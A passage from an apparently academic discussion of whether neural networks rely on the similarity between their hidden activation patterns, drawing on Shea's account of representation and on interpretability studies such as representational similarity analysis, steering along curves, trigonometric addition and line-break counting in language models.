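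These ingredients establish what a processing structure is *useable* for, which Shea distinguishes from what it is *used* for. For example, an animal that chooses the larger number of berries may be using the circuit only to add numbers. Shea does not claim that knowing the task and what a structure is useable for will always settle what it is used for. He says that what makes a useable structure a used one depends on the correct theory of representational content, which he does not try to supply. He also describes his account of useability as a list of relevant factors, not a full theory.

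His examples also leave open how to compare activation patterns in deep networks, because waggles and firing rates each vary along a single dimension. If every firing rate doubled, the rates that had been closest would still be closest. An activation pattern varies along thousands of dimensions, and stretching one of them can change which patterns are closest. One could apply Shea's first ingredient by looking for the property that the next stage responds to. But the next layer of a large network has thousands of units, each responding to its own weighted sum of the activations. Shea does not explain how to combine these thousands of properties into one scale of similarity.

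## What measured similarity between hidden patterns shows

Most researchers choose a standard measure of similarity, such as Euclidean distance. They record a network's hidden patterns for a set of inputs and check which patterns lie close together. This shows how the patterns are arranged, but because the researchers don't change the network, it doesn't show how a different arrangement would affect processing.

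### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, the successor to Laakso and Cottrell's method, has three steps. Suppose a researcher shows four pictures to two networks, one with two hidden units and the other with three. She first records the patterns:

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 5) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Van | (12, 0) | (6, 0, 8) |
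| Lorry | (12, 5) | (6, 4, 8) |

She then calculates the distance between every two patterns within the same network. Four pictures make six pairs:

| Pair | Distance in network 1 | Distance in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 3 |
| Van and lorry | 5 | 4 |
| Cat and van | 12 | 10 |
| Dog and lorry | 12 | 8.06 |
| Cat and lorry | 13 | 10.77 |
| Dog and van | 13 | 8.06 |

Finally, she calculates the correlation between the two columns of distances, which is 0.94. Both networks separate the animals from the vehicles. She could compare a network with a brain or with people's opinions in the same way, because the method only requires a number from each for every pair of pictures. Kieval (2022) explains in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* that researchers often replace Euclidean distance with 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which is unaffected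 by the patterns' overall strength.

### Relatives and photographs

Hidden patterns can have similarities that the inputs lack. In Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), a network learned the relationships within two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and father, it had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs were all equally far apart, but the network recoded each person as a pattern over six hidden units. After the network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts about the families, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation and a third encoded the branch of the family. Hinton identified what the units encoded by inspecting their weights. The network also got most of the four remaining facts right, which suggests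 that its later layers used the similarities between people, although four facts are a very small test.

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, compared image networks with people on a much larger scale. They collected 120 photographs in each of six groups, such as animals, fruits and furniture, and more than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a group from 0 to 10. Ten ratings for each of 7,140 pairs per group came to 428,400 ratings. As the network's measure of similarity, Peterson and colleagues took the dot product of two photographs' patterns in the last hidden layer. In a second analysis, they gave each unit *k* a weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> and calculated the similarity of photographs *i* and *j* as

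Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*ik*</sub> *f*<sub>*jk*</sub>,

where *f*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the activity of unit *k* for photograph *i*. They chose the weights that best fitted the human ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in these ratings that the best network explained, for three of the six groups. The last column gives the reliability of the ratings themselves.

| Photographs | Original patterns | Reweighted units | Reweighted units, tested on new photographs only | Reliability of human ratings |
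|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Mixed objects | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Reweighting stretches the axes of activation space, as in the earlier example of a network whose output stayed the same. The patterns evidently contain much of what people notice, but a plain dot product misses it because of how the axes are scaled. Weights fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation for furniture, whereas weights fitted to five groups together explained between 53% and 63% for the sixth. All these weights were fitted to people's ratings, and the classifier's own output layer has different weights, so the improved fit is not evidence that the classifier relies on the similarities people see.

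### Similarity in deeper layers

In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love (2017) asked how well networks preserve similarity between their inputs. Brain scanners average the activity of about a million neurons at a time, yet they detect that a robin and a sparrow produce similar responses. Guest and Love inferred from this that the brain's code must be functionally smooth, meaning that the similarity of two responses rises in proportion to the similarity of the two stimuli.

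The first test used untrained networks with random weights. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, either a prototype or one of 19 versions of it with increasing amounts of noise. The correlation between the similarity of the inputs and the similarity of the resulting activation patterns was 0.86 at the first layer and 0.22 at the eighth.

Large weights probably caused part of this decline. Guest and Love drew them from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a weighted sum of 100 inputs typically had a size of about 10. Their non-linear function squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1 and turns a sum of 10 into almost exactly 1, so most units ended up near −1 or 1. The usual method for layers of this size gives weights about a tenth as large, which would keep the size of the sums near 1 and should preserve similarity better.

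Guest and Love also examined Inception-v3, a trained image classifier, with 40 photographs from eight categories. In a middle layer, the patterns for lions were more similar to those for robins than to those for guitars. In a late layer, photographs of the same category had similar patterns, but the patterns for mopeds were no more similar to those for sports cars than to those for robins. Guest and Love call these late patterns "symbol-like". The training task may explain them, because it counts every wrong label as equally wrong, so labelling a moped a sports car is as wrong as labelling it a robin.

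Peterson and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in AlexNet, an older classifier. The match with human ratings improved with depth up to the last hidden layer and fell only at the output. But they had reweighted the units first, so similarities between categories could have survived but been too weak to show up in the plain correlations that Guest and Love used.

More recent work on language models also counts against a general decline in similarity with depth. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the patterns for the months, which lie roughly on a circle. When the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer. A language model predicts which words could come next, and related words often fit the same place in a sentence, so similar patterns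 remain useful up to the output. The loss of similarity that Guest and Love found may therefore be typical of classifiers with separate labels rather than of deep networks in general.

### Where the geometry comes from

Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months to a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January appears near February more often than near August, and April near May more often than near November. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the frequency unchanged.

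They prove what follows from it in word-embedding models, simple networks that learn one vector per word from such frequencies alone. For words *i* and *j*, the relevant score is approximately

log(*P*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (*P*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*j*</sub>)),

where *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability that the two words occur together, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> and *P*<sub>*j*</sub> are their separate probabilities. A score of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance would predict. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training makes the dot product of any two vectors equal to the score for their words.

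Suppose, as a small example, that each of the four seasons has a similarity score of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with its opposite. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle in calendar order. This arrangement follows from the scores, without the model being given the fact that the year is a cycle.

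With more words, the theorem predicts further circles in further dimensions, on which the vectors go round twice a year, three times a year and so on. If the scores fall off exponentially with the time between two words, the *n*th circle has a radius proportional to

1 / √(1 + *σ*²π²*n*²),

where *σ* measures how slowly they fall off, in units of half a year. For *σ* = 1, the second circle has about half the radius of the first. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years and a map-like surface for places. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models, although the proofs cover only the simple models.

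The circle also remains when some of the data is removed. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the scores between one month and another, and vectors of 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order. The deletion affects only 144 scores in a table of 25,000 × 25,000, and many other words carry the same information. "Ski" appears with December and "beach" with August, so a model can place the months by the seasonal words that appear with them. Number words, which have no season, could not restore the circle.

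In this account, the arrangement comes from the data, whatever a network later does with it. Compression can also affect it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave a network a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage, and trained it to compress the list into a much smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct it. The layer has fewer dimensions than there are words, so the words' vectors have to overlap, and each word's reconstruction picks up interference from the others. This interference can help when the words tend to occur together, though researchers had mostly treated it as noise.

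Suppose the network calculates a score for "Christmas" by adding 0.7 if that word is present, 0.3 if "December" is present and 0.3 if "snow" is present, then subtracting 0.4. The correct score is 1 if "Christmas" is present and 0 if it is not.

| Words in the passage | Score for "Christmas" |
|---|---|
| Christmas | 0.3 |
| Christmas, December, snow | 0.9 |
| December, snow | 0.2 |
| December | −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0 |

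The related words bring the score for a passage about Christmas close to 1, while the constant and ReLU keep it low elsewhere. The trained network reconstructed "Beatles" better from 81% of the test passages containing it than from the word alone.

The arrangement depends on how much the network has to compress. With 200 hidden dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added a penalty on large weights. They explain this by the size of the weights each solution needs. If each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to about 10,000, whereas projecting all the words onto 200 shared dimensions brings the total down to about 200. As in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, small weights favour organised patterns. As the number of hidden dimensions grew, the directions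 for the months moved towards right angles and their circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals kept their order for longer. A family of patterns can be organised in one network and close to nominal in a larger one trained on the same data.

Similarities between patterns can be accidental when the data contains no correlations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten copies of small networks, trained from different random weights, to see whether the same classes have similar vectors in each copy. The copies' tables of class similarities correlated at only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but at between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. If two networks arrange their patterns alike, the most likely reason may be that they learned from similar data.

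### The same table from different mechanisms

Networks can also have matching tables while responding to different features of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one copy of an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained another copy on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that revealed the category. This second copy learned to rely on the pixel alone. It classified every picture correctly with the pixel and did little better than guessing without it.

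Dujmović and colleagues placed the ten pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between the categories in the first network. When the test pictures contained the pixels, the two networks' tables correlated about as highly as those of two normally trained networks. The correlation was much lower when the pixels' positions were unrelated to those distances. A network that relied only on a small patch also matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normal network did.

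Ordinary pictures, not just laboratory ones, provide the conditions for this coincidence. Cats resemble dogs in shape, colour and texture, and cars resemble lorries in the same ways. A network that tracks texture can therefore produce much the same table as a brain that tracks shape. Dujmović and colleagues do not claim that this explains any particular published result.

The pixel network may well have organised patterns. If nearby pixels produce similar patterns, and later layers rely on that similarity, the patterns could represent the position of the pixel. But the same table of distances fits "position of a pixel" and "kind of object" equally well, so it cannot show which of them the patterns represent.

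The choice of similarity measure adds another uncertainty. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, the philosopher Grujičić discusses an experiment by Ramírez and colleagues on a region of the human brain that responds to faces. They showed people faces turned to five angles and tested two hypotheses, that each neuron prefers one view and that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views. Using correlation, they found that the responses fitted the first hypothesis, but using Euclidean distance, they could not distinguish between the two. Unlike Euclidean distance, correlation ignores the average strength of a response, so choosing between the measures involves an assumption about which differences matter to later processing.

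Grujičić concludes that a match between a network and a brain is not enough to identify the mechanism, since nobody has established which similarity measure is relevant to recognising objects. She suggests checking whether networks that are similar by a given measure also make the same mistakes. Her argument is weaker when comparing two artificial networks, because researchers can use the weights to work out what the next layer responds to, although representational similarity analysis does not use the weights.

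### Distortion in two-dimensional plots

Many papers plot hidden patterns as dots on a page, which loses information that a table of distances retains. In a local code for four animals, every pattern is √2 away from every other. No flat drawing can reproduce this, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far apart. If the four dots form a square, the diagonal pairs look 41% further apart than the neighbours, and a reader could mistake this difference for a fact about the animals.

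Popular plotting methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep near neighbours together, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between distant ones mean little. Prieto and colleagues used UMAP to display their clusters of words, so their plots are better evidence of which words are neighbours than of how far apart the clusters are.

Other plots show only the two directions along which the patterns vary most. This does not bend the space, but it leaves out variation in every other direction. For the months, these two directions contain the first of the circles that Karkada and colleagues predict. If *σ* is 1 and there are many words, that circle accounts for about 59% of the variation.

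### What an observer can decode and what the network uses

A researcher can also train a probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activities that predicts some property of the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one large American city to another, for example, that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They fitted a probe to the hidden patterns of some of the cities, and it explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of the others. No pair of cities occurred twice in the data, so the network could not have learned this map from which cities often appear together. Prieto and colleagues attribute the map to the task, which a network can solve by subtracting coordinates.

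A successful probe shows that the patterns contain the information, but the network might not use it. For example, a probe can read a unit even if the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. Kieval makes the same point about brain recordings, where trained classifiers pick up any correlation, including those that later processes ignore. Reducing the recordings to the few dimensions that vary most does not solve the problem, because those may not be the ones that guide behaviour. Prieto and colleagues tested whether the city network used the coordinates by removing them from the patterns. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 22%, about what guessing among four directions would give.

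The two bakery timers would also have identical tables of distances, although only one of them relies on the similarity between the codes. Recorded patterns therefore don't directly test the second condition for organisation, that downstream processing relies on the similarity. They can show that vehicles differ by degrees and, with an independent source for the contents, such as a calendar or an atlas, they can support the claim that similar vehicles have similar contents.

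## What interventions on activation patterns show

Researchers have to do more than swap complete activation patterns to find out whether a network relies on the similarity between them. Several recent experiments change a pattern gradually, a method called steering, or replace it with one calculated from a formula.

### Steering along a curve and along a straight line

Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between answers to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They intervened on the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32.

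In a model running normally, the researchers had found that distances along the curve of hidden patterns closely matched distances along the curve of outputs. To intervene, they chose a start and an end, such as Monday and Thursday, and drew two paths between their average patterns, one along the curve of hidden patterns and the other in a straight line. At each of 50 points along a path, they put the corresponding pattern into the model, let the run finish and recorded the probability of every day, averaged over 16 prompts.

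Along the curve, the model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of words unrelated to the subject rose above that of any single answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives normally. If *p* is the output after an intervention and *q* is the nearest point on the output curve, the deviation is

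−log Σ<sub>*i*</sub> √(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*i*</sub>),

which is zero when the two are equal. Suppose *q* gives Tuesday 10%, Wednesday 80% and Thursday 10%. An output of 20%, 60% and 20% deviates by 0.02, while one of 50%, 0% and 50% deviates by 0.80. The researchers call the total over a path its energy, and a low energy means that the outputs look natural.

| Subject | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
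|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the energy of the straight paths was 2.8 times that of the curved ones. However, the two methods differed in more than the shape of the path. Steering along the curve changed the pattern only in the 64 directions in which it varied most, while steering along the line replaced the whole pattern. Some of the odd outputs may therefore be due to losing what the prompt had contributed in the other directions.

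The orderly sequence of days is also weaker evidence than it looks. The curve passes through the average patterns for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" at those points. If a network gave the seven days arbitrary codes and looked up the answer for each, a curve through these codes in calendar order would also produce the days in order, and any continuous network would presumably give some mixture of answers in between. The researchers chose the order of the curve for letters and ages, but for weekdays and months they took it from the patterns' positions around a loop. Those positions show that the patterns have a calendar order, but not that the model relies on it.

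The model's normal outputs are better evidence. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. If the codes were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect it to favour the neighbouring days. Similar patterns therefore go with similar outputs here, but this observation alone doesn't establish that the similarity of the patterns is responsible.

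Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of 20 outputs along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for hidden patterns that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and had no information about the curve of hidden patterns, yet the path it found bent towards that curve. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, the path scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for the straight line. For ages it scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24. The search could move only in the 32 directions in which the patterns vary most, so it might have missed other solutions. Within those directions, hidden patterns do seem to have to stay near the curve for the model's output to move smoothly from one answer to the next.

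If so, the straight-line distance between Monday and Thursday is the wrong measure of similarity. Over longer stretches, only the distance along the curve is a good guide to how the output will change, although either measure works between close neighbours, where the line and the curve nearly coincide.

A simpler task shows what can go wrong on a straight path. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The hidden patterns for means from 300 to 700 lay along one curve, and those for different spreads lay along another.

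Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering halfway along the straight line from the average pattern for 300 to the one for 700 produced the right mean but a much too wide distribution. Steering along the curve moved the mean and largely preserved the spread. A correct mean doesn't show that the model has reached the intended distribution, because an even mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

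A wide distribution can arise naturally. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own output shifted quickly to the new mean but became wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path therefore seems to have changed both the mean and the model's uncertainty about it. Measuring similarity along a single line can mislead, because a step that looks like a change in one quantity can also be a change in another.

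### Whether a late layer only mirrors the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished working out the answer. Only four layers remain after layer 28, and words with similar embeddings, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", get similar scores at the final step. The curve might therefore reflect the model's vocabulary, and the similarities might matter only for reading out an answer that the model has found by other means.

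There is evidence that this is partly true of the months. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the same model handles months with ordinary base-10 addition. Asked which month comes four months after June, it adds 6 and 4 to get 10 and gives the tenth month, October. The patterns for the sum, which Feucht and colleagues located in layer 18, repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers rather than every 12. On a circle that repeats every 10, February and December share a position, because 2 and 12 end in the same digit. The ring of months in layer 28 therefore probably holds the result and is not used to calculate it.

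In another of Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the arrangement came entirely from the prompt, not from the ordinary meanings of the words. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the places on a five-by-five grid. The prompt was a list of 2,048 words recording a random walk between neighbouring places. To predict the next word, the model had to work out from the list which words were neighbours. The hidden patterns for the words formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Distances along this sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the sheet of outputs, while the correlation for straight-line distances was 0.90. On a larger grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

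Steering in one direction along the sheet moved the model's position on the grid horizontally and left its vertical position almost unchanged, and steering in the other direction did the reverse. Steering along a straight path again made the position jump. These results are better evidence than the weekday results that a model can create an organised family for a new subject and use it immediately.

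The correlations for the grid need careful interpretation because adjacent places have no correct next word in common. Every step of the walk leads to a square of the other colour, as on a chessboard. The patterns for adjacent places are therefore close, but their outputs should be very different when compared directly. Measuring distance along a sheet hides this difference because it adds up steps of roughly equal size, so distant places come out far apart. Adjacent patterns represent similar positions on the grid, which the model has to turn into different predictions.

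Wurgaft and colleagues report an even larger contrast, 0.99 for distances along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, in a small network that predicts the next frame in a video of a car in a valley. But they calculated the "output" from the distances between the hidden pattern and the average pattern for each position of the car, so the two curves were bound to agree. The pictures the network produced are more informative. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the hidden pattern followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped when the pattern followed the straight line.

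The same network is also an exception to the rule that similar patterns have similar contents. Its curve nearly closes on itself, so the pattern for the car at the left-hand wall is close to the pattern for the car at the goal on the right. Someone judging by straight-line distance would conclude that the network represents the two ends of the valley as almost the same place.

### Adding numbers by turning dials

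The base-10 patterns that Llama uses for months are part of a more general method for adding numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models on all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of them right. In each model, the pattern for a number *a* was close to a mixture of the values

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

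The cosine and sine give each number a position on a circle, and this position repeats every *T* steps. Together with the steadily growing *a*, they trace a helix in several dimensions.

Each circle works like a dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Take 27 + 15. On the dial that repeats every 10, each number is worth 36°:

| | Dial that repeats every 10 | Dial that repeats every 100 |
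|---|---|---|
| 27 | 252° | 97.2° |
| 15 | 180° | 54° |
| Total | 432°, which is 72° past a full turn | 151.2° |
| Reading | last digit 2 | 42 |

The large dial could give the answer by itself, but 42 and 43 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would confuse them. They are 36° apart on the small dial, where 42 and 52 coincide, so the model needs the large dial to distinguish those two. Sums can exceed 100, so the model also needs the straight part of the helix to tell 42 from 142.

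The model has no angles to add, only cosines and sines, but a standard formula gets from one to the other:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

For 27 and 15 on the small dial, this is (−0.309) × (−1) − (−0.951) × 0 = 0.309, which is the cosine of 72°. In the model GPT-J, attention copies the patterns for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the total, and later layers use it to produce the answer.

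Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with a variant of activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the pattern for that number with one calculated for the right number from the helix formula. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer in the best layer. For comparison, it also shows the effect of patching in the complete natural pattern, only the nine directions in which the patterns varied most, or a pattern calculated from a formula with powers of *a* instead of circles.

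| Task | Complete pattern | Helix | Nine directions | Powers of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Whether *a* is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solving *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, nine calculated values describing a helix reproduced most of the effect of the complete activation pattern, which has thousands of values. Removing the helix from the pattern impaired addition about as much as removing the whole pattern. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Numbers left out of the fitting also lay at their expected positions on the helix.

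These controls make addition a good example of processing that relies on organised patterns. A look-up table would work equally well whether or not the codes for 27 and 28 fitted the same formula. In the helix, adding one to the first number rotates each circular component by a fixed angle, whatever the second number is, and the same operation gives the right total for thousands of sums. Shea illustrated the same benefit with neurons that add firing rates, although here the operation is a rotation.

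This similarity is unusual because numbers with the same last digit can have similar patterns, as can numbers of similar size. For example, 27 and 37 have the same position on three of the four dials. Both kinds of similarity matter for addition. The helix did less well for division, multiplication and the equation, where the nine directions had a larger effect, so the patterns must have further structure that these tasks use.

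The evidence for the dials is also stronger than the evidence for how the model turns them. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer the method largely from the helix for the total at the last token, which another method could also produce. They mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each built into particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 2 could fit either account. If the rules of thumb were unrelated to one another, the adding step would be more like the bees with thirteen mechanisms than the bees with one.

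### Counting characters to the end of a line

The clearest case of a network that relies on similarity is a language model predicting when to start a new line. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, and a model receives tokens and cannot see the page, so it has to count characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

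In one of their prompts, lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model has to start a new line, whereas "tin" would fit on the current one.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activation patterns for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. When the researchers removed these six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse where a new line was due and hardly changed elsewhere. They also subtracted the average pattern for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they limited the edit to the six dimensions.

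The model computes how much room is left by comparing the count with the width of the line. It stores the width at the end of the previous line, as a position on a second curve. Some of its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module, compare the two positions. In the residual stream, the patterns for a count and an equal width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. A head's query and key weights rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so that the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly less than the width.

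In a simplified version with a single circle, each character corresponds to 2°, so a count of 42 lies at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. The head turns the count by 16°, or eight characters. The two patterns then point in the same direction, and if both have length 1, their dot product is 1. At a count of 12, the turned pattern lies at 40°, 60° short of the width, so the dot product is only 0.5. With the same weights, the dot product peaks at a count of 72 in a text 80 characters wide.

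If the model stored the count as a single number, the dot product would multiply the count by the width, and the result would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One head is not precise enough to distinguish every distance from the end of the line. The first head Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Other heads turn the curve by different amounts and respond most at other distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances. In later layers, the patterns for the room left and for the length of the next word lie almost at right angles, so a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

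This case meets all three conditions for organisation. The patterns for different counts are similar to varying degrees, one rule relates them to the counts, and the next step is a dot product, whose value depends on how closely two patterns match. The rotation is also visible in the head's query and key weights, but not in those of a random head in the same layer.

This case may go beyond organisation. It is a good candidate for a structural representation by Shea's definition, because the match between the count and the width is a relation between two vehicles that are present together, it affects what happens next, and it corresponds to a relation between the things the vehicles stand for, namely how much room is left.

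As the difference between two counts grows, however, the similarity between their patterns ripples rather than falling steadily, because 150 patterns are squeezed into six dimensions. The cosine between the patterns first falls below zero and then rises above it again, so two distant counts can have more similar patterns than two counts that are moderately far apart. The model still works despite these false matches because softmax gives nearly all the attention to the strongest match. The model relies on the similarity between close patterns and has to suppress some of the similarity between distant ones.

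Todd and colleagues found a similar helix for character counts in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain it sharply increased the model's errors, but removing three random dimensions had no effect. The method therefore works on models from more than one company.

### Training the patterns instead of the answers

If later layers rely on the arrangement of the patterns, improving the arrangement should improve the answers. Todd and colleagues tested this on month arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B is always right when the sum of the month's number and the months to be added is 12 or less, but gets 36.3% right when sums go up to 96. They trained a small set of additional weights to move the patterns in layer 18 towards perfectly even circles, without checking the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% achieved by ordinary training on the answers. On line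 breaks, training the arrangement of the helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

A further test complicates the apparently strong support from these results. Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles from the trained model into the original one, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Copying the improved helix reduced the line-break error only from 13.5 to 12.9. For the months, most of the gain appeared when they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models' patterns differed most.

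Training the circles must therefore have changed other parts of the patterns, and those changes produced most of the improvement in the answers. The experiment shows that the arrangement is closely tied to whatever the model uses, but not that a tidier arrangement improved the answers. It is weaker evidence that processing relies on similarity than the helix and line-break experiments are.

### Patterns that the network never produces

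An intervention can mislead by putting a network into a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural patterns of a layer with two units fill a disc of radius 5 around zero, so that (5, 0) and (0, 5) lie on its edge. An experimenter who combines the first value of (5, 0) with the second value of (0, 5) gets (5, 5), which is 7.07 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods on real models, and all three produced patterns outside the natural range.

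Some of these patterns are harmless. If the next unit has weights 4 and 3, adding (3, −4) to a pattern changes the unit's weighted sum by 12 − 12 = 0, so the unit responds as before. Others can activate a normally idle part of the network. Suppose a later unit turns on only when both activities exceed 4. No natural pattern in the disc can turn it on, but (5, 5) does. If this unit pushes the output in the direction the experimenter predicted, she will take the result as confirmation, although the network normally reaches the same output in another way.

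This objection is most serious for the straight paths, which leave the region where natural patterns lie. The jumps and blurs show how the network responds to patterns that would almost never occur in normal use, and they provide little evidence about how it processes natural ones. Even on the curve for weekdays, the points between Tuesday and Wednesday are guesses, because the researchers fitted the curve to only seven averages.

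Ruling out such points altogether would be too strict, because Shea's processing structures consist of dispositions, which can extend to cases that have not occurred. But the result counts only if the network handles the new pattern by the same route as the old ones, and the output alone isn't enough to establish that.

The interventions in the work on addition and line breaks are less likely to create patterns that the model would not produce. The calculated patterns for addition stand for actual numbers and lie close to the patterns the model produces for them. For line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one real count with another and left the rest of the pattern unchanged. They analysed the attention heads without intervening, by working out the rotation from the weights.

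### Subjects with an order of their own

Researchers chose weekdays, months, letters, ages, numbers and character counts because they come in a fixed order. To fit a curve and move along it, researchers must know in advance which values are adjacent. Experimenters gave even the unrelated words an order by placing them on a grid.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that the answers display the order directly. They say nobody has yet tried the method on a model's refusals, flattery or persuasion. Sarfati and colleagues likewise restrict their conclusions to numerical settings. They could estimate the direction that detects a mean of 350 from the directions for 300 and 400, but they do not expect this to work for a list such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, because nothing lies between one animal and the next.

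Animals resemble one another to different degrees, and activation patterns in image networks reflect this. But a network that names the animal in an image must output a single name, and it might output the same name for a range of patterns. The experiments with ordered subjects cannot rule this out, because their tasks reward a network for keeping neighbouring values distinct.

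## Regions of activation space that work like symbols

A network that treats a whole range of patterns as the same symbol would be an exception to Shea's claim, and Shea describes how such a case could arise. Suppose downstream processing divides a layer's activation space into ten regions, responding differently to each region but in the same way to every pattern within it. Two patterns in the same region then count as the same symbol, while patterns in different regions count as different symbols even if they lie close together. The regions are symbols in the narrow sense because only sameness and difference matter to processing.

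An observer who compared such patterns would still find that similar ones usually have the same content, because close neighbours mostly share a region. But the degree of similarity would not matter. A pattern near the edge of the shirt region would represent a shirt just as one in the middle does, and would be no closer in meaning to a coat.

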